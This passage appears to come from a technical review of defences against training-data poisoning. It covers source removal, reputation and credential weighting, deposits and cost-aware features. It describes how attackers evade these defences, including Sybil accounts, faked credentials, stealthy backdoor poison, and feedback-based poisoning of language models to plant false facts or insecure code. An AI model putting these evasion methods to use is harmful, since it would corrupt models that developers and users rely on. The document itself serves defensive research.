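With 10% of devices compromised, removing sources was worse than doing nothing. This happened in only one of the 21 settings that Baracaldo and colleagues tabulated, but many defenders would expect an attack of about this size or smaller. With 70 records per device and 10% of devices compromised, removing sources gained only 0.2 points, and RONI again did better. Baracaldo and colleagues blame false positives. Their rule removes a source if accuracy is even slightly higher without it, which can happen by chance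 for an honest source.

Their account of what happens when half the devices are compromised is inconsistent. They write that neither defence improved accuracy once 50% or more were compromised, and explain that both models then learn mostly from poison. That result is from a test with 100 records per device. Their table covers 10, 50 and 70 records per device, and at 50% compromised it shows the defence raising accuracy from 50%, which is no better than guessing between two classes, to 67%, 83% and 72%. The explanation should apply to those settings too. The rise to 83% and fall to 72% also suggest that the averages are noisy.

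When the test was repeated in the 2018 paper with 100 records per device and 300 verified records, the defence still improved accuracy with 70% of devices compromised. So the defence can probably help even when most devices are compromised, if the developer has enough verified data, though the model will still be much less accurate than one trained on clean data.

### Changes in the follow-up

In 2018 Baracaldo and colleagues added a threshold to reduce false positives. The developer sets it by measuring how much accuracy changes when data known to be good is left out. In each of 20 trials, the developer replaces a random batch of untrusted records with an equally large batch of verified ones, trains with and without the verified batch, and measures the difference in accuracy on the remaining verified records. The developer then removes a source only if training without it improves accuracy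 by more than the average difference plus one standard deviation.

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources will still exceed that threshold and be wrongly flagged. Baracaldo and colleagues note that a developer can raise it and accept that more poison gets through. The calibration also uses up verified data. If each source sends 100 records, every trial takes 100 verified records for training, plus others for the comparison.

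When there are very many sources, even a whole source may have too little effect to measure. One suggested remedy is to train on 10 to 20 randomly chosen sources, with and without the suspect source, and average the results over several draws. Each source is then a larger part of the training data, just as each email was when RONI used only 20.

The follow-up also contains the only test of the version without verified data. In this version, the evaluation data is partly poisoned, so the method depends on most of it being clean. The test used the digit data with one to four of 12 devices compromised, and averaged the results of five trials. The defence improved accuracy with one or two compromised devices, but with three, a quarter of the total, accuracy was no better than without it. The paper says elsewhere that the defence still helps at 25%, but this experiment contradicts that.

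### Sources that work together

Removing a suspect's records from the evaluation data doesn't help if an accomplice's records are still there. In the 2018 paper's example, two compromised devices, A and B, together shift the boundary so far that B's false labels count as correct. Training without A moves the boundary partway back, so B's records count as errors and accuracy on the evaluation data falls from 89% to 78%. A therefore appears honest. An accomplice can also make an honest device look poisoned.

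B is still detectable in this example, so Baracaldo and colleagues suggest testing the cleared sources again each time the developer removes one, and retesting removed sources in case the accomplice's data made them look poisoned. The number of training runs then grows with the square of the number of sources. Grouping the data into fewer, broader sources may reduce the number of runs. For example, if one factory owner can access all the sensors on a site, the developer can treat the site as a single source.

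A worse problem arises when two sources each supply enough poison to cause the same error. Removing either one leaves the error in place, so neither appears responsible. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied methods that trace an attack to its source after the model is in use. They found that in an idealised setting, removing one data owner at a time "fails catastrophically" if just two owners hold the same poison. Their alternative scores each owner by how closely the changes its records make to the model's parameters match the changes that would produce the observed error. Two owners with the same poison would both score highly, because the score doesn't depend on removing either of them.

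### Attacks that don't lower accuracy

Baracaldo and colleagues tested only poison meant to lower overall accuracy. Backdoors barely change overall accuracy, so comparing models trained with and without a source's data will usually miss the source of a backdoor. The researchers say a developer can choose a different measure of performance, but the developer doesn't know which inputs to test until the attack is discovered.

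Lin and colleagues start from a wrong prediction that someone has already noticed. They train many models, each on a random selection of sources, and record how strongly each model makes the same wrong prediction. A regression then estimates how much each source contributes. If $U(S)$ is the strength of the wrong prediction after training on a selection $S$, the contribution of source $n$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(S \cup \{n\}) - U(S)\right]$$

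averaged over random selections of the other sources. Some selections contain very little of the other poison, so the effect of source $n$ can show even if it is hidden in the full dataset. This also helps with duplicated poison, because some selections will include one copy and not the other.

They tested this on real groupings with planted poison:

| Dataset and grouping | Sources | Poisoned sources | Precision | Recall | Models trained (approx.) |
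|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST handwriting, by user | 3,578 | 10 | 100% | 78.9% | 1,890 |
| ImageNet photographs, by web address | 5,025 | 5 | 100% | 78.0% | 740 |
| Amazon reviews, by user | 1,000 | 11 | 99.0% | 97.3% | 2,630 |

Almost every source that Lin and colleagues flagged was poisoned, which is much stronger evidence than the simulations with a dozen devices. Recall was lower, and an attack may still work if a fifth of the poisoned sources remain. The number of models to train grows with the number of poisoned sources, but only slowly with the total number of sources. Even so, the Amazon test needed more training runs than leaving out each of the 1,000 users in turn would have. Lin and colleagues also set the number of models using the true number of poisoned sources, which a real defender wouldn't know.

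### Mixed, unusual and newly created sources

Removing a whole source loses no good data if all its data is poisoned, as in the IBM simulations. But if an attacker controls a camera for only one day in a year, the developer has to either keep the poisoned images or discard a year of good ones. Grouping by both camera and date would reduce the loss, but each group would be smaller and its effect harder to measure. Lin and colleagues instead search at two levels, using the same trained models for both. They sorted 300,000 Amazon reviewers into 300 groups, found the poisoned groups, and then looked for the poisoned reviewers inside them. With 1,500 models, they found 60% of the poisoned reviewers and wrongly flagged almost no others, while searching all the reviewers directly with that many models found none. A developer can also give a doubtful source less weight instead of removing it.

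Honest sources with unusual data can also be rejected. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) describes a test of RONI in federated learning with ten honest participants and five fake ones. Each honest participant had images of only one digit, while the validation set contained all ten digits equally. RONI rejected all five fakes and nine of the ten honest participants. Only 36% of those it rejected were fake, barely above the 33% that rejecting everyone would give. This version scored individual model updates, which is harder than judging a source's full dataset. But training with and without a hospital's full dataset could also lead to its rejection if the hospital treats a rare disease and the verified set contains few such patients.

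*Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that leaving out each participant in turn failed to expose the one malicious participant when all of them had similar data. That participant tampered with its model update, not its data, so the result is only indirect evidence about data poisoning.

Finally, grouping by source helps only if new sources are hard to create. Suppose the two attackers in the example of the 12 suppliers send their 200 false readings from 200 new accounts. Removing any one of these accounts changes the mean from 26.67 to 26.60, just as removing a single record did, and the developer now needs 211 training runs instead of 13. This attack is difficult if each new source needs its own physical sensor or bank account, but not if it needs only a free email address.

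## Weighting sources by reputation and by how their data behaves

A developer who doubts a source but has no proof against it can give its data less weight in training instead of removing it. The weight can depend on how the source's records behave, on the supplier's credentials and track record, or on both.

### Why records are easier to judge together

Suppose a phone keyboard learns from its users' typing, and honest users choose a certain word over its alternative half the time. The developer can't tell from one choice whether a user is honest. But an honest user who makes 100 choices will usually pick the word between 40 and 60 times, so a user who picks it every time stands out.

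Suppose attackers control 10% of the users. If the developer pools everyone's choices, the attackers can pick the word every time and raise its overall share from 50% to 55%. If the developer looks at each user's 100 choices together, the attackers have to stay near 60% to pass, which raises the overall share to only 51%. With 10,000 choices per user, honest users stay within about one point of 50%, so the attackers can move the overall share by only about 0.1 points.

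Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how far this can go. Each source supplies a batch of $k$ records, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the sources is malicious. The attackers may choose their data after seeing everyone else's. Honest sources may differ a little, up to a distance $\eta$ from the true frequencies, where distance means the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes. The best possible method then has an error of the order

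$$\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Qiao and Valiant also proved that no method has a better-than-even chance of getting the error below $2\eta + \varepsilon/\sqrt{2k}$, however many sources there are. If 10% of sources are malicious and honest sources don't differ at all, this minimum is 0.01 with 50 records per source and 0.001 with 5,000. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) shows that if a developer doesn't know which records came from the same source, the minimum is 0.1 however much data there is. In the keyboard example, an error of 0.1 is the shift from 50% to 55%.

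The $\eta$ term doesn't shrink as sources send more records. If honest users really do type differently, an attacker can hide within that variation.

These are limits on what is possible, and practical methods have weaker guarantees. Qiao and Valiant proved their result only for $\varepsilon$ below 1/900, and the running time of their main method grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Jain and Orlitsky's method is fast and has a guarantee for up to 40% malicious sources, but the guarantee includes a factor of 100, so with 10% malicious sources it improves on the 0.1 minimum only when each source supplies more than about 23,000 records. In simulations the method did much better, coming close to one that was given a list of the malicious sources.

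Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, extended the idea from word frequencies to classifiers. An attacker who can alter any 10% of the individual records can prevent every learning method from having a better-than-even chance of an error below 20%, even if a perfect classifier exists. But an attacker who controls fewer than half of the sources cannot stop the developer from approaching the best possible error as each source sends more data. This assumes that all honest sources draw from the same population.

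Two of their other results matter in practice. A developer who merges all the sources before applying a robust training method loses the advantage. The number of records per source also has to grow, because adding more small sources may not help. An attacker with hundreds of small accounts is therefore hard to stop in theory, as well as in the example of the 200 new accounts.

### Weighting sources against a verified set

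Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give a rule for setting the weights when the developer has a small verified set. The developer first measures how much each source differs from that set. Let $L_i(h)$ be the average loss of a model $h$ on source $i$ and $L_V(h)$ its average loss on the verified set. The discrepancy is the largest gap that any model of the chosen type could show:

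$$d_i = \max_h \left| L_i(h) - L_V(h) \right|$$

If a source has flipped its labels, a model that does well on the verified set does badly on the source, and the discrepancy is large. The developer then chooses source weights $\alpha_i$, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, to minimise

$$\sum_i \alpha_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of records from source $i$. Each record in that source gets the weight $\alpha_i/m_i$. The first term favours sources that resemble the verified set. The second favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible. With a very large $\lambda$, every record counts equally, and with $\lambda$ near zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to the verified set. The developer picks $\lambda$ by trying several values and checking the resulting models on held-out parts of the verified set.

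For three sources with 100 records each and discrepancies of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, setting $\lambda = 10$ gives weights of about 0.415, 0.415 and 0.17. The third source therefore counts less than half as much as each of the others. If $\lambda$ is below about 5.7, the third source gets no weight.

Konstantinov and Lampert compared their method with training on the verified set alone, which the IBM experiments on removing sources did not do. They split a set of animal photographs into 60 groups of 500, treated each group as a source, and kept one as the verified set. They then corrupted some of the other 59, for example by shuffling labels or blurring images. They tested 85 recognition tasks with six types of corruption, which gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted sources. With 10 corrupted sources, their method was clearly better than the verified set alone in 505 comparisons.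 With 55 corrupted sources, it was clearly better in 325, and it was never clearly worse.

The gain was smaller on Amazon reviews, where nobody had tampered with the data but reviews of other products were only partly relevant. Error was 28.9% with weighted sources, 30.1% with the 100 verified reviews alone and 31.2% with all the data merged.

None of the corrupted sources was designed to look normal. If an attacker mixed a little poison into a lot of good data, the source would probably keep most of its weight. If poison replaces 1% of a source's records, any model's error rate on that source changes by at most one percentage point, so the discrepancy rises by at most 0.01.

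### ANML: adding what is known about the supplier

The methods so far use only the data. ANML, short for Attribution-Native Machine Learning, also uses information about who supplied it. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, give each record a weight that is the product of four factors, each between 0 and 1:

$$w_i = q_i \times v_i \times r_i \times T_i$$

The factor $q$ measures whether the record affects the model in the same way as other records do. The record's gradient, $g_i$, is the direction and size of the change it would make to the model's parameters. ANML adds up the squared distances from this gradient to its $k$ nearest neighbours and rescales the total so that the most typical record gets 1 and the least typical gets 0:

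$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2, \qquad q_i = 1 - \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

This scoring comes from Krum, a defence for federated learning. The factor $v$ measures whether anyone has verified the data, and $r$ measures the contributor's track record. Zahn and colleagues suggest these values:

| Status of the data | $v$ | Status of the contributor | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
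| Independently reproduced | 0.90–0.95 | Top contributor in the field | 0.90–0.95 |
| Peer-reviewed | 0.80–0.90 | Established, good record | 0.70–0.90 |
| From a verified institution | 0.60–0.70 | New | 0.30–0.50 |
| Supplier's word only | 0.20–0.30 | History of poor data | 0.10–0.30 |
| Flagged or retracted | 0.05–0.10 | | |

The last factor, $T = e^{-\delta \Delta t}$, reduces a record's weight as its age $\Delta t$ in years increases. The rate $\delta$ depends on the field. It is 0.001 for mathematics, so a record's weight halves in about 700 years, and 0.1 for fast-moving research, where it halves in about seven.

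For example, a two-year-old record from a peer-reviewed dataset in a fast-moving field, supplied by an established contributor, might have $q = 0.8$, $v = 0.85$, $r = 0.8$ and $T = e^{-0.2} = 0.82$, which gives it a weight of 0.45. A brand-new record from an unknown contributor, with $q = 0.9$, $v = 0.25$, $r = 0.4$ and $T = 1$, gets 0.09. The second record is newer and its gradient is more typical, but it counts for a fifth as much.

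Multiplying has a drawback, because one wrong factor can ruin the whole weight. Zahn and colleagues recommend a blended version instead. It uses softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive shares adding up to 1, and applies it separately to the gradient scores and to the credentials:

$$w = 0.5 \cdot \text{softmax}(q) + 0.5 \cdot \text{softmax}(v \cdot r)$$

with $T$ multiplied in afterwards. If the two records above were the whole dataset, their weights would be 0.46 and 0.44. The blended version hardly separates them, because softmax compresses scores between 0 and 1 so much that the largest share is never more than 2.7 times the smallest. That would make it a weak defence if the developer used the weights directly. In their experiments Zahn and colleagues used them mainly to rank the records, then trained on the top 70% and discarded the rest.

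A third version, which they call adaptive gating, decides how far to rely on the credentials:

1. If the lowest value of $v \cdot r$ in the dataset is above 0.35, keep every record with equal weight.
2. Otherwise, compute the correlation between $q$ and $v \cdot r$ over all records.
3. If the correlation is above 0.3, use the blended weights. If not, ignore the credentials and use $q$ alone.

### How much the credentials helped

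The main test used Wine, a dataset of 178 wines in three classes. Zahn and colleagues gave 30% of the training records wrong labels and averaged the results of 100 trials. Error was 26.0% with equal weights and 12.4% with gradient scores alone. Multiplying in verification lowered it to 7.6%, and adding reputation lowered it to 4.6%. Adding the age factor raised it to 5.5%, since the data had no meaningful dates. In a separate test where older labels were out of date, the age factor helped the blended version at only one of four ageing rates.

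They also report that 99.2% of the records kept by the blended version were clean, compared with 85.1% for gradient scores alone. Since 30% of the records were poisoned and the method discarded 30%, these figures imply a recall of about 98% and a false-positive rate of about 0.8% for the blended version, compared with about 65% and 15% for gradient scores alone.

Zahn and colleagues simulated all the reputation and verification scores, knowing which records were poisoned. In the main scenario, they gave at least three-quarters of the poisoned records low values on each score. The tests therefore show how useful credentials would be if they were that accurate, but not whether real credentials are. The share of records discarded also happened to equal the share that was poisoned, and a real developer wouldn't know the poisoned share.

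Zahn and colleagues then varied how closely the credentials tracked true quality. This is the change in error compared with gradient scores alone, where a plus sign means fewer errors:

| Correlation with true quality | Multiplied | Gated | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −79% | 0% | −5% |
| 0.3 | −31% | 0% | +8% |
| 0.5 | +6% | +14% | +25% |
| 0.7 | +40% | +35% | +45% |
| 1.0 | +80% | +80% | +80% |

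They conclude that credentials help only if their correlation with quality exceeds about 0.5. That holds for the multiplied version, but the blended version gains a little even at 0.3. They describe a correlation of 0.7 as realistic but don't measure it for any real group of contributors.

The benefit was much less consistent on larger datasets, again with 30% wrong labels:

| Dataset | Records | Equal weights | Gradient scores alone | Blended |
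|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,797 | 27.3% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Covertype | 20,000 | 29.3% | 34.1% | 28.8% |
| Adult Census | 32,561 | 18.9% | 17.7% | 17.3% |

On Covertype, the blended version was only half a point better than no defence. Even the largest of these datasets is tiny by current standards. Zahn and colleagues tested only small neural networks and did not test backdoor attacks.

### Judging contributors instead of records

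Another ANML experiment tests the theory's claim that records are easier to judge together. Zahn and colleagues divided Digits among ten contributors, four of them malicious. Some of the wrong labels were obvious, and others were easy to confuse with the correct ones. They compared scoring each record with scoring each contributor.

When all the errors were obvious, scoring records reduced the model's error by 57.5% and scoring contributors reduced it by 74.3%, or 1.3 times as much. When all the errors were subtle, scoring records reduced it by 16.7% and scoring contributors by 87.8%, or 5.3 times as much. Subtle errors were hard to spot individually, but a contributor who made many of them was still easy to identify.

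The malicious contributors apparently sent only bad labels, which is the easiest case for this method. The description of the experiment is also confusing in places. For example, it includes cats and dogs among the easily confused classes, although the dataset consists of handwritten digits.

### When attackers fake their credentials

A developer who relies on credentials gives attackers a reason to fake them. In another test on Wine, Zahn and colleagues gave many of the attackers high verification and reputation scores. The blended version's error rose to 20.5%, compared with 9.3% for gradient scores alone. The gated version detected that credentials and gradient scores no longer agreed and ignored the credentials in every trial. Its error was also 9.3%. When attackers also made their records' gradients look typical, the blended version's error was 15.4% and the gated version's was 9.0%,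 again the same as gradient scores alone.

Zahn and colleagues prove that the gated version, by design, gives the same result as equal weights when all credentials are high, and the same result as gradient scores alone when credentials and gradient scores disagree. This doesn't establish their broader conclusion that it never does worse than the best available baseline, because neither of these is always the best baseline. On Covertype, gradient scores alone gave 34.1% error, while no defence gave 29.3%. If attackers faked their credentials there, the gated version would fall back to gradient scores alone and do worse than no defence. On Digits, gradient scores alone are also worse than no defence, by one point.

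The gated version could fail even without faked credentials. A low correlation between credentials and gradient scores doesn't show which is wrong, and on Covertype the gradient scores were misleading. The gated version could then discard accurate credentials and keep the misleading scores. Zahn and colleagues give no result for the gated version on that dataset.

The gate's first step has a different weakness. If every contributor, including the attackers, has high credentials, the gated version keeps all the data without checking the gradients, which would give an error of about 26% on Wine. This didn't happen in the tests because only some of the attackers had faked credentials and the others had low scores.

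### Reputation earned from past behaviour

ANML takes a contributor's reputation as given, so somebody has to compute it. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, do this for federated learning, by checking the model updates that contributors send. Everyone starts with a neutral score of 0.5. In each round a detector accepts or rejects each update, and the score moves towards 1 or 0 accordingly. In simplified form, with $C$ as the result of the latest check, the rule is

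$$\text{new score} = 0.95 \times \text{old score} + 0.05 \times C$$

With this rule, a contributor's score rises from 0.5 to 0.96 after they pass 50 checks in a row. If the contributor then turns malicious and fails every check, the score takes 13 rounds to fall below 0.5. To limit this delay, Bouchiha and Blanc make the score respond faster over time and use a longer-term reputation that falls faster than it rises.

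The reputation scores can only be as accurate as the detector. Bouchiha and Blanc simulated the scores of 14 honest and six malicious contributors, using each detector's measured error rates. With most of the good detectors, honest contributors ended with scores of around 0.80 and malicious ones with around 0.08. With a detector that had flagged nobody, the averages were 0.97 and 0.76, so a developer might well have trusted the attackers.

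Under the two backdoor attacks in the study, even Bouchiha and Blanc's own method wrongly rejected about a quarter of honest updates. Each wrong rejection lowers the contributor's reputation, which can reduce the influence of their later updates.

### Newcomers

A new contributor has no track record, so the developer can't tell an honest newcomer from an attacker with a fresh account. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem for online communities in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*. When new identities are easy to create, people can misbehave and start again under another name. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment at first, but this distrust also harms the honest ones.

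Zahn and colleagues measured something close to that effect in a test where a quarter of the records were malicious and the rest came in equal parts from novices, intermediate contributors and experts. ANML kept 100% of the experts' records, 78% of the novices' and none of the attackers'. It always kept 70% of the data, and 75% was legitimate, so it had to discard some good records, nearly all of which came from novices. Gradient scores alone did worse, keeping 75% of the novices' records and 31% of the attackers'.

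Real newcomers may do worse than the novices in this test, who had verification scores of 0.4 to 0.6. The suggested score for data that only its supplier vouches for is 0.2 to 0.3. Multiplying that by a new contributor's reputation gives $v \cdot r$ between 0.06 and 0.15, which is close to the range simulated for attackers. One such newcomer is also enough to move the gated version past its first step, so it can start discarding data even when nobody is attacking.

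As a remedy, Zahn and colleagues suggest keeping a contributor's reputation at 0.4 or above for their first ten contributions, though they didn't use this rule in their tests. It would help honest newcomers, but an attacker could exploit it by abandoning each account after ten contributions. Sending the 200 false readings from the earlier example would take 20 accounts, so the rule is safe only if accounts are hard to obtain.

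### Caps and deposits

A developer can make manipulation harder by limiting how much each account may contribute. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows why this may be necessary. In its experiments on language models trained with user feedback, a single ordinary user could plant false facts or make the model write less secure code for everyone, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes.

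*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a cost model for a similar problem, fake votes in public rankings of language models. Applied to training data, an attacker who needs $N$ records, with a cap of $m$ records per account, pays about

$$N \times c_{\text{record}} + \frac{N}{m} \times c_{\text{account}}$$

where the two values of $c$ are the costs of one record and one account. Suppose an account costs $5. With a cap of 100 records, the 200 false readings need two accounts, which cost $10. With a cap of ten, they need 20 accounts, which cost $100. If accounts are free, the cap adds no cost.

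A low cap also makes attackers harder to identify, because the developer has fewer records by which to judge each source, and it wastes data from large honest suppliers, such as a hospital with 10,000 records. The developer can avoid both problems by accepting all of a source's records but capping their total weight in training.

Deposits put a price on each record instead. Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, designed a scheme for a shared model that anyone can help to train:

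1. A contributor submits a record with its label and pays a deposit, which is larger if someone has updated the model recently.
2. Other contributors have time to submit corrections. Harris and Waggoner suggest at least a week.
3. If the model then agrees with the label, the contributor gets the deposit back.
4. If the model disagrees, contributors whose earlier records passed this check can claim shares of the deposit. The more of their records have passed, the larger their share.

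The last rule makes it harder for attackers to recover their own deposits through a second account, because that account must first supply good records and can then claim only part of the money.

In *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, Harris (2020) simulated the scheme with one honest and one malicious contributor, three simple models and three datasets. The malicious contributor was willing to pay about twice as much per record and always submitted the wrong label. In every case the honest contributor profited and the malicious one lost money. Most of the models stayed accurate, but one model's accuracy on fitness-tracker data dropped sharply several times before recovering.

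The scheme would be less effective against attacks subtler than always submitting the wrong label. Refunds depend on the model's predictions, so an attacker whose poison changes those predictions gets the deposit back. Clean-label poison would probably match the model's predictions from the start. An honest contributor who submits a correct but unusual record may lose the deposit. Harris and Waggoner acknowledge that contributors may prefer to submit only data the model already classifies correctly, which is safe for them but does little to improve the model.

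*Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism* (2024) avoids some of this by tying the refund to accuracy on a fixed base dataset, measured with and without the new data. But a backdoor barely changes accuracy, so an attacker who plants one could expect to get the deposit back under this scheme too.

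## Choosing and weighting features by how hard they are to fake

Attackers can fake their credentials and much of what a record contains, but some features, such as the age of an email's sending domain, are harder to fake. A defender can give these features more weight, either in the model or in a separate detector for poisoned data.

### Weights in the model and in the detector

An attacker only needs to change the features a model relies on. Suppose a spam filter gives points for ten suspicious words and blocks any email that scores 5 or more, and a spammer's email contains all ten. If one word is worth 9 points and the other nine share 1 point, the spammer gets through by dropping that one word. If each word is worth 1 point, the spammer has to drop six words.

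Globerson and Roweis (2006) designed classifiers to perform as well as possible when an attacker deletes the most important features, and tested them on spam filtering and handwritten digits. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed keeping a filter's weights as even as possible, so that a spammer has to change more features. Both methods protect a trained filter from altered emails but do not protect its training data.

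In a detector, the weights determine what counts as unusual. Let $m_j$ be the typical value of feature $j$, $s_j$ its usual variation among honest records and $w_j$ its weight. A record's distance from normal is then

$$D(x) = \sum_j w_j \frac{|x_j - m_j|}{s_j}$$

Suppose a detector looks at an email's wording and the age of its sending domain, and flags any email with a distance above 4.5. The first two columns show how far each email is from typical, in units of the usual variation:

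| | Wording | Domain age | Distance with equal weights of 1 | Distance with weights of 0.4 and 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 4 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Email B | 1 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The detector flags A when the weights are equal and B when domain age has more weight. A might be an honest newsletter with odd wording, while B might be an attacker's email with ordinary wording and a week-old domain. If the attacker perfected the wording, B's distance would only fall to 4.8, so the detector would still flag it. But the detector would also flag email from any honest new business whose domain is equally young.

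The defender can weight each feature by the attacker's cost of changing it. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* models the total cost as the size of the change in each feature multiplied by a cost per unit, summed over all features. If the detector uses those unit costs as weights, a record's distance from a typical record equals the attacker's cost of making it look typical.

### Estimating manipulation cost

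Real prices are hard to find, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, sort features into four classes of manipulation cost: negligible, low, medium and high. They consider what a change costs in money, whether it would stop the attack from working, and whether it would make the attacker more conspicuous. Raising a feature can cost much more than lowering it, so each direction gets its own class. These are some of the 25 features they used to detect malicious links on Twitter:

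| Feature | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | Negligible | Low |
| Tweets sent by the account | Negligible | Medium |
| IP addresses in the chain of redirects | Low | Negligible |
| Geographical distance covered by the chain | High | Negligible |
| IP addresses per final page | Low | High |

Spammers often use hacked or rented servers scattered around the world, so they can't easily shorten the distance between the servers. To spread the final page over more addresses, they have to rent more servers from hosts that tolerate criminal content, and these are expensive.

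The next step is to turn the classes into limits on what an attacker can do. With every feature scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker can move feature $j$ anywhere in the range

$$[x_j - l_j,\; x_j + h_j]$$

where $l_j$ and $h_j$ are smaller for costlier changes. In one version the limits were 0.12 for negligible cost, 0.06 for low, 0.03 for medium and zero for high. An attacker whose tweet count is 0.50 could therefore change it to anything between 0.38 and 0.53.

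Chen and colleagues train decision trees, which classify a record by repeatedly checking whether a feature is above a threshold. For each possible threshold, their algorithm finds the training records that an attacker could push across it. It assigns each of these records to whichever side makes the split worse, then chooses the threshold that still splits the records best. Features that are easy to change therefore tend to make poor splits.

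This version multiplied the attacker's minimum cost of evading the classifier by 10.6. It also wrongly flagged about 2,900 (4.09%) of the 71,070 harmless tweets in the test as malicious, up from about 630 (0.89%).

Chen and colleagues also tested an older method that treats all features as equally easy to change. One of their 19 cost-based models was harder to evade than the mildest version of the older method and had about half the false-positive rate, 2.65% versus 5.49%. Stronger versions of the older method were harder to evade than any of the 19, but their false-positive rates were 7.3% and 12%. Knowing the costs therefore mainly helped the classifier wrongly flag fewer harmless tweets.

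### What changes when the attacker poisons training data

Chen and colleagues built their method against attackers who alter inputs to a finished model. A spammer's link has to lead to a malicious page, so the spammer still needs the servers behind it. But a poisoned training record can be a harmless tweet with a harmless link, whose hard-to-fake features are all normal. A feature therefore helps against poison only if a normal value is hard for the attacker to produce even in a harmless record. Provenance fields, such as the physical device or bank account behind a record, may meet this condition.

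Faking the feature must also cost the attacker money again for each new batch of poison. If an attacker buys an old domain for $500 and sends 5,000 emails from it, each email costs only ten cents, so the defender still has to cap the number of records from each source. The defender also has to measure the feature independently, because an attacker can write any date or location into a record for free.

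These conditions are hard to meet when a neural network extracts its own features from an image. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes attacks that alter training images until the network extracts almost the same features from them as from a chosen target. The attacker needs computing time and some knowledge of the network, but doesn't have to buy anything comparable to an old domain.

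Finally, the weights have to come from a source the attacker can't influence, which rules out the usual practice of using the training data to determine which features matter.

### Poisoning the choice of features

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three common methods that choose features while fitting a linear model. All three minimise the average loss plus a penalty on the feature weights:

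$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

LASSO uses the sum of the absolute weights as the penalty $\Omega(w)$, which drives many weights to exactly zero and so drops those features. Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks large weights but keeps more features. The elastic net mixes the two penalties.

The task was to detect malicious PDF files from how often each of 114 keywords appeared in them. The researchers trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 others and averaged five runs. They then added up to 75 poisoned files to the training set. When all 75 were added, they made up 20% of the enlarged set, and LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. The errors of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less.

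The choice of features broke down much earlier. Xiao and colleagues compared the top $k$ features before and after poisoning. If the two lists share $r$ features out of $d$ in total, their stability index is

$$\frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

With 114 features and lists of 30, the index is 1 if the lists are identical and about zero if they share eight features, as expected from random choice. With less than 5% poison, or at most 15 files, LASSO's index was already close to zero. The elastic net's index also fell quickly, while ridge's was more stable. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge did better because it spreads weight over more features, so each training record has less influence on which features are chosen. This gives some support for using even weights to defend against poisoning, but ridge's error still rose almost as much as LASSO's.

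The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only a set of files similar to the training data. Keeping the training data secret can help more in other cases. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that there are problems where LASSO is very likely to be safe from an attacker who can't see the data but is easily attacked by one who can. In these problems, a little poison can make LASSO select one particular irrelevant feature, and the attacker needs the data to find out which. Malicious PDFs probably resemble one another enough for a similar set of files to reveal the weak points.

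A developer can avoid this attack by choosing features before looking at the untrusted records, using either verified records or knowledge of how hard each feature is to fake. Xiao and colleagues did not test any defence.

### Features that matter to the model

Another approach is to limit the detector to the features that matter most to the model, since a backdoor has to affect some of them to work. Developers can find these features with scores that measure how much each one contributes to the model's decisions. But *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers can also use these scores to choose which features to target.

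They added 6,000 poisoned but harmless programs to a malware classifier's training data, about 1% of the total, all correctly labeled. They then tested three detectors on the 32 most important features. Isolation forest looks for records that are rare and different from the rest, density clustering looks for tight groups, and spectral signatures looks for records that stand out along the data's main direction of variation. These are the results for a classifier built from decision trees:

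| Detector | Simple attack: poison caught | Clean files removed | Stealthy attack: poison caught | Clean files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 |
| Density clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 |

Against the simple attack, isolation forest caught all the poison when it used only the chosen features, but only about 1% when it used every feature. With the chosen features, it also removed about 4% of the roughly 300,000 clean files. Using every feature may have worked so poorly because distances become less informative when a detector uses thousands of irrelevant measurements.

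The stealthy attack used combinations of values common in harmless programs. Against this attack, isolation forest removed 3.4% of the poisoned files and 3.0% of the clean ones, which is hardly better than picking files at random. The other two detectors removed a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones.

However, making the attack stealthier also made it weaker. The poisoned classifier still recognised 83% of malware carrying the trigger, compared with 59% under the simple attack. Severi and colleagues found a similar difference with a neural network.

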